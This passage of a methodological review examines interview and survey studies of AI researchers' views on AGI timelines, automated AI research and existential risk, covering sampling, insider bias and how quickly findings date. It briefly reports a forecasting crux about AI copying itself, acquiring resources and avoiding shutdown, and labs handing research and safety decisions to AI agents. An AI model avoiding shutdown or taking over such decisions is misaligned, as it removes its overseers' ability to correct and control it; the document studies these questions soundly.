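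Another baseline comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of specialists in natural language processing published three months before ChatGPT was released. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field. Of those, 74 per cent thought recent research had brought AGI significantly closer, compared with 37 per cent of the others. Repeating the survey would show whether the two opinions changed together. Linking the answers to respondents' publications, with their consent, would show whether their research topics changed too.

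But besides changing expectations, ChatGPT attracted money and students and gave researchers something new to study. A specialist in summarising documents might have switched topics without thinking about AGI, because ChatGPT was already good at summaries. Asking researchers why they switched would help identify such cases, although their memories may be unreliable by now.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is a better test of whether money affects which problems researchers choose, because it had nothing to do with progress in AI. An investigator could compare the fund's grantees with similar researchers who had other funders. Suppose that 60 per cent of the grantees' papers were about AI safety before the collapse and 40 per cent afterwards, while the share in the comparison group fell from 50 to 45 per cent. The estimated effect of losing the money would be a fall of 15 percentage points,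 which is the grantees' 20-point fall minus the other group's 5-point fall. If the professors who had regarded the fund's money as just another grant returned to their old subjects, their work on AI safety had probably depended on the money and not on longtermist beliefs.

FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. The comparison still works if ChatGPT affected both groups equally, but grantees who were already thinking about AGI may have reacted more strongly. The scandal also embarrassed effective altruists, so some grantees may have changed topic, or just stopped using the label "AI safety", to avoid the association. Other funders may have replaced part of the money. A foundation could avoid most of these problems by drawing lots among applicants it considers equally good, then comparing the later work of those who were funded with the work of those who were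 not.

Gates's interviews come closest to an experiment on beliefs, because some researchers reported lasting effects in a follow-up. However, the interviews had no comparison group, Gates relied on self-reports, and people who took new actions may not have changed their research topics. An experimenter could randomly assign researchers to an hour's conversation about either AGI or another subject, then compare the papers they write over the next three years. Field's short readings had no detectable effect even on opinions, so anything much shorter than Gates's conversations probably wouldn't be worth testing.

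## How far can the samples and interpretations be trusted?

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research and interviewed 25, a response rate of 14 per cent. Twenty of the 25 ranked this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but nobody knows what the other 157 think. The share of all 182 who hold this view could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of the 157 agree, to 97 per cent, if all of them do.

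Neither extreme is likely, but a milder assumption also changes the result a lot. Suppose the 157 who didn't take part held the view half as often as those who did, at 40 per cent instead of 80. Then about 45 per cent of everyone on the list would hold it, which is a minority instead of a large majority. More interviews wouldn't solve this. If the team had invited ten times as many people and got the same response rate and answers, the possible range would still run from 11 to 97 per cent.

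Nonresponse could bias the sample in either direction. Researchers who think an intelligence explosion is nonsense may delete an email about it, which would leave the sample with too large a share of worried researchers. The share would be too small if lab scientists who take the danger very seriously are too busy to reply or afraid of their employers. The invitation list could give some clues by showing whether lab staff or known critics of the idea declined more often than others. Asking everyone who declined a one-line question would help more.

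*Studying People to Study AI* argues that the differences it measured are probably larger in reality, because researchers who dislike studying people were presumably less likely to take part. That would follow if the missing people were mostly technical researchers. But if sociotechnical researchers with little enthusiasm for interviews also stayed away, those who took part would be keener than their discipline as a whole, and the measured gap would be too wide.

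Small samples can also miss an opinion altogether. Suppose a tenth of a field holds some view. A randomly chosen interviewee has a 90 per cent chance of not holding it, so the chance that none of 17 interviewees holds it is 0.9^17, or about 17 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for McLean's 17 interviews, the 25 by Field and colleagues, and the 92 people whom Gates chose at random.

| Share of the field that holds the view | Missed by 17 interviews | Missed by 25 | Missed by 92 |
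|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 28% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 17% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

Only Gates sampled at random. McLean deliberately looked for variety, which can work better because an interviewer who knows that a view exists can look for someone who holds it. It can also fail, as it did when nobody at MIRI was available. Snowball sampling probably does worse than the table suggests, because people tend to recommend colleagues they know, and ten acquaintances may hold fewer different opinions than ten strangers. Asking for likely dissenters, as Field and colleagues did, should help.

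### When is it fair to ignore the percentages?

Qualitative researchers can reply that these calculations don't address their aim, which is to find the range of reasons people have. One interview is enough to show that a reason exists. If a single lab scientist explains why a company might keep its best model for itself, the explanation is worth knowing however many people declined to be interviewed. A sociotechnical researcher told Bo's team that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" with the right questions and careful work, and blamed the field's obsession with scale for the reluctance to accept this. Field and colleagues defend their study similarly, saying they make no definitive claims about a consensus among AI researchers.

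This is a good defence of the reasons they report, but not of the counts. Their abstract gives the counts, 20 and 17 out of 25, before any of the reasons, and their conclusion says participants converged on automation as a high-priority risk. Someone who reads "20 of the 25" will naturally apply it to AI researchers in general, and a policymaker who quotes it will probably leave out the limitations. The team could keep these figures out of the abstract if it doesn't want readers to generalise from them.

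Even a claim to have found the range of reasons needs some evidence, such as how many new reasons came up in the last five interviews. If none did, more interviews with similar people would probably add little. The milestones that participants suggested to Field and colleagues don't look complete by this standard, because several came from one person each.

### Can people at AI companies speak freely?

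Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, describes two interviews with staff at the same technology company, both conducted for the three-country study of AI imaginaries. One was easy to arrange and took place online. The interviewee, whom Richter calls Tom, writes the company's speeches. He was punctual and helpful, and described a "vision of AI everywhere" in sentences that could have gone into a speech. He offered no inside information, made no careless remarks about company politics and did not mention confidentiality agreements.

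The other interview, a week earlier, had been much harder to arrange. It took personal introductions and two attempts at scheduling, and the interviewee chose to meet in person outside the city so that nobody would recognise her. She began by saying that AI had enormous economic and social importance. Later she called the industry's language of higher purpose "a running joke" among critics inside and outside the companies, who notice a new euphemism whenever the old one wears out.

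The two interviews show that the route to an interviewee affects the answers. A researcher who had gone only through official channels would have met Tom and written about an optimistic company. The woman in the second interview may well have been franker, but people who agree to meet an academic in secret are more likely than their colleagues to have complaints, and they too may say what they think the listener hopes to hear. Tom may also believe everything he says in his speeches.

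Confidentiality agreements can also hide the best reason for a forecast. Suppose a lab scientist has watched an unreleased model complete a research project. She can tell an interviewer that she expects automation soon, but not why. In the transcript, she would look the same as a colleague who had only heard that opinion from others. Field and colleagues let participants skip any question and asked them to speak for themselves, not their employers. This makes it easier to talk, but participants might skip a question either to protect a secret or because they have no opinion.

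Anonymity is supposed to reduce the risk, but it is hard to protect in a small field. Field and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms and described affiliations in general terms. But they also named the conference workshops where they found eight participants, and the workshops' lists of presenters are public. Their table of participants describes one person only as a doctoral student, but an appendix names the student's university. A colleague who combined such details with a distinctive opinion might well guess who was speaking. Lab staff who realise this will speak more carefully than the promise of anonymity suggests.

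McLean, by contrast, named many respondents. Readers can check what these experts say against their publications, and the experts risk their reputations if they talk nonsense. But they may also be less candid, because their employers can read the interviews.

### Do insiders or outsiders make better interviewers?

Gates, McLean and Field all have ties to the AI safety community. The MATS training programme funded the study by Field and colleagues, and some participants were contacts from the programme.

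There is a strong case for having insiders do this research. They can get interviews that others can't, which is important because Richter describes finding anyone in the technology industry to interview as a constant struggle. They also know the vocabulary. If someone mentions scalable oversight in a 40-minute interview, an insider can ask a difficult follow-up question instead of asking what it means, and can tell a familiar slogan from an original idea. Interviewees will argue with a colleague, as Richard Ngo did when he found the flaw in McLean's question. Insiders don't necessarily protect their own side. McLean, for example, published a long list of complaints about the community that employs him.

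When insiders share the premises of the people they study, this may be easier to see in their questions than in their conclusions. In the last part of their interviews, Field and colleagues asked what risks automation would bring, how these compared with other risks from AI, how to reduce them and where to draw red lines. That part had no matching questions about benefits, so a participant who mainly expected automation to bring cheap medicines would have had to raise this unprompted. The interviewers did ask earlier whether participants' colleagues were worried or excited, so the protocol wasn't entirely one-sided.

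The best argument for studies by outsiders is that some questions rarely occur to people who already accept the answers. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a study of how effective altruists decide what to fund, asks how AI safety became a priority for Open Philanthropy. By its account, the funder talked informally with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned of the danger. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the subject than Nick Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. The people who warned of the danger were therefore also the main authorities on whether it was real. This doesn't make them wrong, since hardly anyone else had studied the question, but it is a good reason for caution when an interviewer finds that people who later received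 Open Philanthropy grants agree with each other.

Outsiders can also overlook differences within a group. The same study says that effective altruists relied mainly on entrepreneurial intuition to judge how urgent AI safety was, but its evidence comes from the staff of one funder. It also describes Open Philanthropy's inquiry as a "shallow investigation", which is the funder's own name for a brief first look at a possible cause. An insider would probably have explained the term to readers, who could otherwise take it as an accusation of carelessness.

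Later citations can flatten a study's findings further, as happened with Ahmed and colleagues' work. Ahmed met many people who liked the community but didn't share its beliefs. *Studying People to Study AI* cites the research, together with another critical article, for the charge that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and related movements foster ideological homogeneity. The sentence containing the citation doesn't mention the people who disagreed.

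In a position statement, Bo's team explains that all its members have done research with human participants and that three also work with technical AI safety. They were studying whether the field undervalues their own kind of work, so they had an interest in the answer. The statement doesn't remove that interest, but it helps readers see where to be suspicious. Studies by insiders and by outsiders would both benefit from such a statement.

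### Who decides what an answer means?

Two careful analysts can find different themes in the same interviews. If a professor says that automation "could be very dangerous, but so could lots of things", one analyst may label her as concerned and another as unconcerned. Severin Field conducted the interviews and then developed the themes alone, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that they therefore have no measure of reliability.

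Researchers usually check the reliability of labels by comparing those of two analysts who work independently. Simple agreement overstates reliability because some labels match by chance. For example, if two analysts each label 20 of 25 transcripts "concerned" and their labels match in 21 cases, they agree 84 per cent of the time. Assigning the same number of labels at random would give 68 per cent agreement on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here that is 16 percentage points out of 32, or 0.5.

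Many qualitative researchers dislike such statistics. They argue that a second analyst is most useful for suggesting a meaning the first one missed, because interpreting a conversation isn't like taking a measurement. Bo's team came closer to this approach. The first author drafted the list of themes, two others refined it by labelling the material independently, and the whole team settled the final version through discussion. Either method would probably have helped Field and colleagues, whose abstract and results don't always match. But two analysts with the same training may agree because they have made the same mistake.

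Field and colleagues also let participants review their own quotations before publication. This catches transcription errors, and people may speak more freely if they know they can withdraw a sentence later, but it also lets nervous employees remove their most interesting statements. The larger weakness is that participants don't necessarily see how the researchers categorized them. Sending each participant a line such as "we classified you as expecting labs to keep these models internal" would take little time and would catch mistakes that only the participant could recognize.

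For some questions, Claude chose the category. The team gave it one anonymised transcript at a time, in separate sessions so that one interview couldn't influence the next. In the team's published example, Claude had to find the relevant passages, quote them exactly, choose one of four positions and say whether the evidence was explicit or implicit. The count of 20 worried participants apparently comes from this procedure too, since one of the charts made from Claude's labels covers the same subject.

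Claude, which classified the participants' remarks, is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. It might have interpreted remarks about AI companies in Anthropic's favour. There is no evidence that it did, and it is hard to say which answer Anthropic would prefer on a question like whether labs will keep their best models secret. The printed consent script covers recording and deletion but doesn't mention that an AI company's product will classify what participants say, which someone who works for a competitor might have wanted to know.

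A less obvious flaw is that the prompt included the kind of organisation each participant came from. Field and colleagues then used Claude's labels to compare lab staff with academics. If Claude associated professors with scepticism, it could have labelled their ambiguous remarks as sceptical and exaggerated the difference between the groups. Leaving out the affiliation would have been easy, although some transcripts would still have revealed it. With only 25 transcripts, a person could also have labelled them all by hand and compared the results with Claude's, as Koçak and colleagues' reviewers did with a sample of their much larger collection.

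Nobody else will be able to do this later, because the team promised to delete the anonymised transcripts. Gates asked interviewees for permission to publish theirs, and 83 of the 97 agreed. Anyone who doubts Gates's labels can read those transcripts and label them again. Lab employees might refuse permission more often, so an interviewer may have to choose between open data and frank answers. A confidential archive open to approved researchers would be a reasonable compromise.

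### What happens when the two sides question each other?

An interviewer can misunderstand an expert without either of them noticing, but an opponent who has to summarise the expert's argument back to her will soon discover any misunderstanding. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how this worked in the adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

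The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In an earlier tournament, all 11 sceptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

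Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds about the long-term risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

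The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the political response to AI, which they could have learned about from the news. The most promising shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

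Low forecasts partly explain why the cruxes were weak. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will later raise it to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent.

Concerned and sceptical participants listed much the same arguments for each side, so they probably didn't disagree mainly because they were unaware of each other's case. They also agreed that AI would very likely outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals when humans arrived.

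Only the sceptics had preparatory reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, so the project was a better test of whether more exposure would worry sceptics than of whether it would reassure the others. The institute also chose people for their strong disagreement, so the size of the gap between them can't be used to estimate disagreement in the field as a whole. Most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters rather than machine learning researchers, who may have different reasons for doubt.

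The exercise also does not show who is right. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from the earlier tournament on 38 questions and found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This is some evidence against the sceptics' sense of how fast things change, but good benchmark scores are only weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

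The project is easier to check than most of the interview studies. The journal Risk Analysis published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the anonymised forecasts and analysis code. The staff also showed participants some results and invited them to correct the interpretation.

Researchers could use the same method on interviews. An insider and a critical outsider could first agree on which passages would count as evidence for shared beliefs, then each label Gates's 83 published transcripts without seeing the other's work. They could publish every disagreement along with the sentence that caused it.

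## How quickly do the findings go out of date?

Gates's published transcripts record what researchers thought in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so relabelling them can't show what researchers think now. Interviews and surveys about AI go out of date unusually quickly.

### How much does AI change before a study comes out?

METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time can be used to estimate roughly how much AI advances during a delay. If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in *L* months. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, during a six-month delay.

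Field and colleagues finished their interviews in September 2025 and published about six months later. Some participants described systems that could handle programming tasks of one to two hours. If that length doubled every four months, it would have reached roughly three to six hours by publication.

AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. On 31 October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, was still describing the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The previous survey took only about three months to come out. Researchers answered it in October 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues released the results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of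 AI*. The journal version followed in 2025.

The table applies the formula to these delays, with a slower doubling time for comparison.

| Publication | Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey, preprint | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Field and colleagues | About 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
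| AI Impacts' 2023 survey, journal version | At least 14 months | At least 11 times | At least 3.4 times |
| AI Impacts' 2024 survey | 21 months | 38 times | 6.2 times |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, especially for long delays. Findings also continue to go out of date after publication. The interviews by Field and colleagues were 14 months old in November 2026, which means growth by a factor of 11 if the doubling time is four months.

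The formula measures change in only one aspect of the technology and does not measure changes in researchers' opinions. A researcher who expected this growth in 2025 has no reason to change her mind when it happens, while a colleague who expected progress to stall does. To find out how quickly opinions go out of date, we need to compare opinions from different years.

### How fast have opinions changed?

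AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when they expect there to be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, the median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Some other publications give 2060 for the 2022 survey.

The last column of the table shows how far the median would move during a 21-month delay if opinion kept changing at the same rate.

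| Surveys compared | Time between them | Median moved earlier by | Equivalent over 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | About 6 years | 2 years | 7 months |
| 2022 and 2023 | 14 months | 12 years | 18 years |
| 2023 and 2024 | 14 months | 5 years | 7.5 years |

A 21-month delay would hardly have mattered before 2022, but it would have made the results badly misleading around the release of ChatGPT. If opinion had kept moving at the same rate as between the last two surveys, which is only an assumption, the median forecast would already have been about 2034 or 2035 when AI Impacts published its median of 2042.

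Some of the jump between 2022 and 2023 may come from a change in who answered, because AI Impacts recruited from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023. The 2024 survey also used six, so the five-year shift is probably better evidence of a real change in opinion. But AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample contains too few researchers from frontier labs, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds participants.

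Confusing two differently worded questions is still a much bigger mistake than relying on answers from the year before. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence.

AI Impacts surveyed different people each time, so its medians can't show whether individuals changed their minds. To find out, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's answers across the two years. For these 49, the date by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Since three years had passed between the surveys, the expected wait had grown by 11 years.

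The change wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 49 people. It is still a reason not to assume that progress in AI always makes researchers expect AGI sooner. Forecasts for some nearer achievements moved earlier instead. In 2016, researchers saw an even chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, but in 2019 they said 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain this. Researchers could evidently expect more of language models' writing without changing their forecasts for AGI.

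For *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, published in September 2023, Hautala and Heino interviewed 35 people who worked on AI and robotics. The interviews took place between autumn 2018 and summer 2019. Most interviewees thought AGI would come, but their estimates of when ranged from 15 to 300 years away. Hautala and Heino conclude that even these practitioners did not anticipate how fast AI would progress or how widely tools such as ChatGPT would spread.

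Hautala and Heino give two possible reasons. Their interviewees worked outside the leading companies and may not have known how advanced some systems already were. People also tend to judge progress by comparing AI with humans, which can be a poor guide because AI learns differently. The first explanation is plausible, but Hautala and Heino interviewed nobody inside the leading companies, so they can't show that insiders foresaw more. The practitioners didn't foresee how much would change before AGI, but their most optimistic estimate of when it would arrive hasn't failed yet, because 15 years from the interviews is 2033 or 2034.

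The newest figures come from a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. Only 3.9 per cent thought nobody could build it, whereas about 22 per cent of Gates's interviewees had said in early 2022 that it would never happen. The two groups are too different for an exact comparison, and Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks, which is easier than replacing all human jobs. Even so, the belief that AGI will never happen has probably become less common.

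### What happened to the predictions of 2025?

Field and colleagues' interviews contain several predictions specific enough to compare with events. The lab scientist who assumed a four-month doubling time expected 40-hour tasks by the spring of 2027, which implies tasks of about 14 hours by November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues also give a four-month doubling time, so the assumed pace has held up so far. The 40-hour prediction isn't due yet, and it will be expensive to check because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend a working week on each test task.

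The labs' own figures, which Pistillo and colleagues collected for Apollo Research, suggest that AI has reached the second of the three stages that most participants described, in which it carries out parts of projects by itself:

- Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. This figure is from August.
- In more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work, AI does at least large parts of the job under close human direction.
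- Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, as of November.
- OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, also as of November.

There are only early signs of the third stage, in which AI runs complete research cycles. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Pistillo and colleagues claim in their summary that companies increasingly hand over safety assessments and model release decisions to AI. But in their detailed discussion, they describe the evidence more carefully and say that people still make such decisions and set the broader research direction.

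Each company chooses which figures to publish and how to define them, so nobody can compare Claude's 26 per cent with OpenAI's 5.7 workdays. An agent's workday may also produce much more or much less than a person's. The share of code written by AI doesn't show that AI has met the Chinese professor's milestone of 10,000 correct lines. Companies have reported that their teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

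The professor's other prediction, that people would become the bottleneck, looks more accurate. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. If people answered instantly, a session would take about a fifth of the time. The company as a whole would speed up by less than that, because one person can run several sessions at once and experiments still need computing power. The professor expected this bottleneck once AI ran complete research cycles, but it has appeared while people still direct most of the work.

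Pistillo and colleagues report a METR estimate that AI used inside Anthropic is probably making the company's models improve at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A non-profit researcher had told Field and colleagues to look for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. The two numbers measure different things, but a twofold acceleration is well short of what most people mean by an explosion, and it doesn't show whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner.

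The prediction that labs would keep models capable of AI research for internal use has partly come true. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies acknowledge the agents they use internally are the real frontier of AI capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

But using a model internally before releasing it isn't new. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other preparations before it released GPT-4. Participants mostly expected companies to hold models back to stay ahead of competitors or to save computing power for research. From outside, this would look much the same as a company delaying a model because it failed a safety test, or selling it with its most dangerous abilities restricted. No one can tell whether participants were right about the reasons without knowing which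 models a company could safely have sold but didn't.

### Which findings are likely to last?

Researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive go out of date fastest. Anyone who cites a median forecast should say when researchers gave it, and forecasts from before ChatGPT are now mainly of historical interest.

The bottlenecks that participants name probably go out of date quickly too, partly because companies work hard to remove them. Once AI writes code much faster, the slowest remaining step limits the whole process. In 2025, participants mentioned computing power most often, whereas Anthropic's newer figures point to people taking too long to reply. Computing power may be just as scarce as before, but a ranking of bottlenecks from 2025 could already be wrong.

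Findings about standards of evidence may last longer. A new model won't quickly change how professors review papers, or the habitual scepticism that academics described in the 2025 interviews. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 per cent of researchers still said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, a view that academics often expressed to Field and colleagues. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18 per cent held this view and also said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. Researchers can apparently change their predicted dates a great deal and still believe that AGI needs a breakthrough.

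Judging by the growth in applications to training programmes, the career route into AI safety that Ahmed and colleagues described survived the loss of the FTX Future Fund, but the argument that hardly anyone works on the problem became much weaker.

Divides between institutions also seem durable. In 2018 and 2019, many of Hautala and Heino's interviewees complained that a few huge corporations controlled the data needed for AI, and people in small companies and universities felt powerless to change this. In 2025, Field and colleagues found a divide between frontier labs and academia. However, the two studies covered different people in different countries, and the later divide was mainly about expectations rather than power. The divide also does not prevent collaboration, as the joint paper by Chan and colleagues shows.

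The evidence that any of these findings last is weak, because nobody appears to have repeated one of the interview studies with the same people and questions. Hiring, training and peer review usually change slowly, which is the main reason to expect them to keep doing so, but AI could disrupt this too. If agents take over the tasks that junior researchers now learn from, labs may recruit fewer beginners, and an account of career routes could go out of date as quickly as a forecast.

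### What could researchers do about it?

Researchers have several ways to reduce the problem, at very different costs.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated interviews with the same people | Years of work, and participants who drop out | Shows who changed their mind and why |
| Dated quotations | Almost nothing | Shows how old each opinion is |
| Quick preprints | Mistakes that reviewers might have caught | Can save a year or more |
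| Archived transcripts | Work on consent and anonymity, and perhaps less frank answers | Lets others ask new questions later |
| Long-term fieldwork | Years of work and access to a workplace | Shows how practices change |

Repeated interviews address the problem most directly. Interviewing 25 people for 50 minutes every six months over two years would take about 104 hours across five rounds. Shortening the interviews to 15 minutes after the first round would reduce the total to about 46 hours. That would be enough time to ask each person for a timeline, the main bottleneck and what has changed since the last interview.

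Dropouts are a serious risk. Zhang and colleagues could match only 14 per cent of the people they contacted, and at that rate a study that began with 25 people would end with three or four. Frequent contact should help, as should asking during the first interview for permission to follow up. The interviews could also influence the people being studied, as Gates's apparently did. Interviewing some new people in each round would help separate that influence from changes in the field.

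Questionnaires can cover many more people than interviews. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2025, one quarter of the experts saw an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30 per cent. Asking the experts again would show whether the two groups had moved closer together, and interviewing a few people from each could reveal why.

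In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times within a few weeks, normally after seeing a summary of the group's answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study with 272 experts in late 2025. This design can show how experts respond to each other, but it is too short to show how they respond to a year of new models.

Every study should date its quotations, at least to the nearest month, because doing so takes little effort. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported in September that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". "Now" and "near term" would mean little without the date. AI Impacts also interviewed Christiano in 2019, about reasons to expect AI to be safe by default. That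 was a different question, but because both statements carry his name and a date, an interviewer could show him the old one and ask what changed.

Filmed interviews can provide the same sort of record. The non-profit Palisade Research has released 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded with current and former lab employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says that Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews are more useful as a starting point for following these individuals than as evidence of what lab employees believe. Viewers also need to know when each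 interview took place, because films, like papers, can come out months after the interviews.

Quick preprints are usually worth the risk of mistakes. AI Impacts released its 2023 results at least 11 months earlier by not waiting for a journal, and reviewers could still examine the paper afterwards. A colleague with a free afternoon could have noticed the conflicting figures in Field and colleagues' abstract and results, just as reviewers might have. A team could publish its basic counts within a few weeks and take longer over the interpretation.

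Archived transcripts can remain useful even after the opinions in them are out of date. Hautala and Heino plan to place a limited set of their transcripts in a Finnish data archive, where others could look for early signs of developments that the original interviewers had no reason to ask about. Field and colleagues decided to delete their transcripts, which protects the participants but prevents anyone from returning to the interviews once it becomes clear which predictions were right.

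Long-term fieldwork is the slowest remedy and the worst way to learn what researchers currently expect. But an ethnographer who stays at a lab for three years can see whether a forecast comes true and how people respond. They might abandon a project, move the date, or insist that they had predicted the outcome all along. If the lab allows it, the ethnographer could publish short reports during the fieldwork, each marked with its date.
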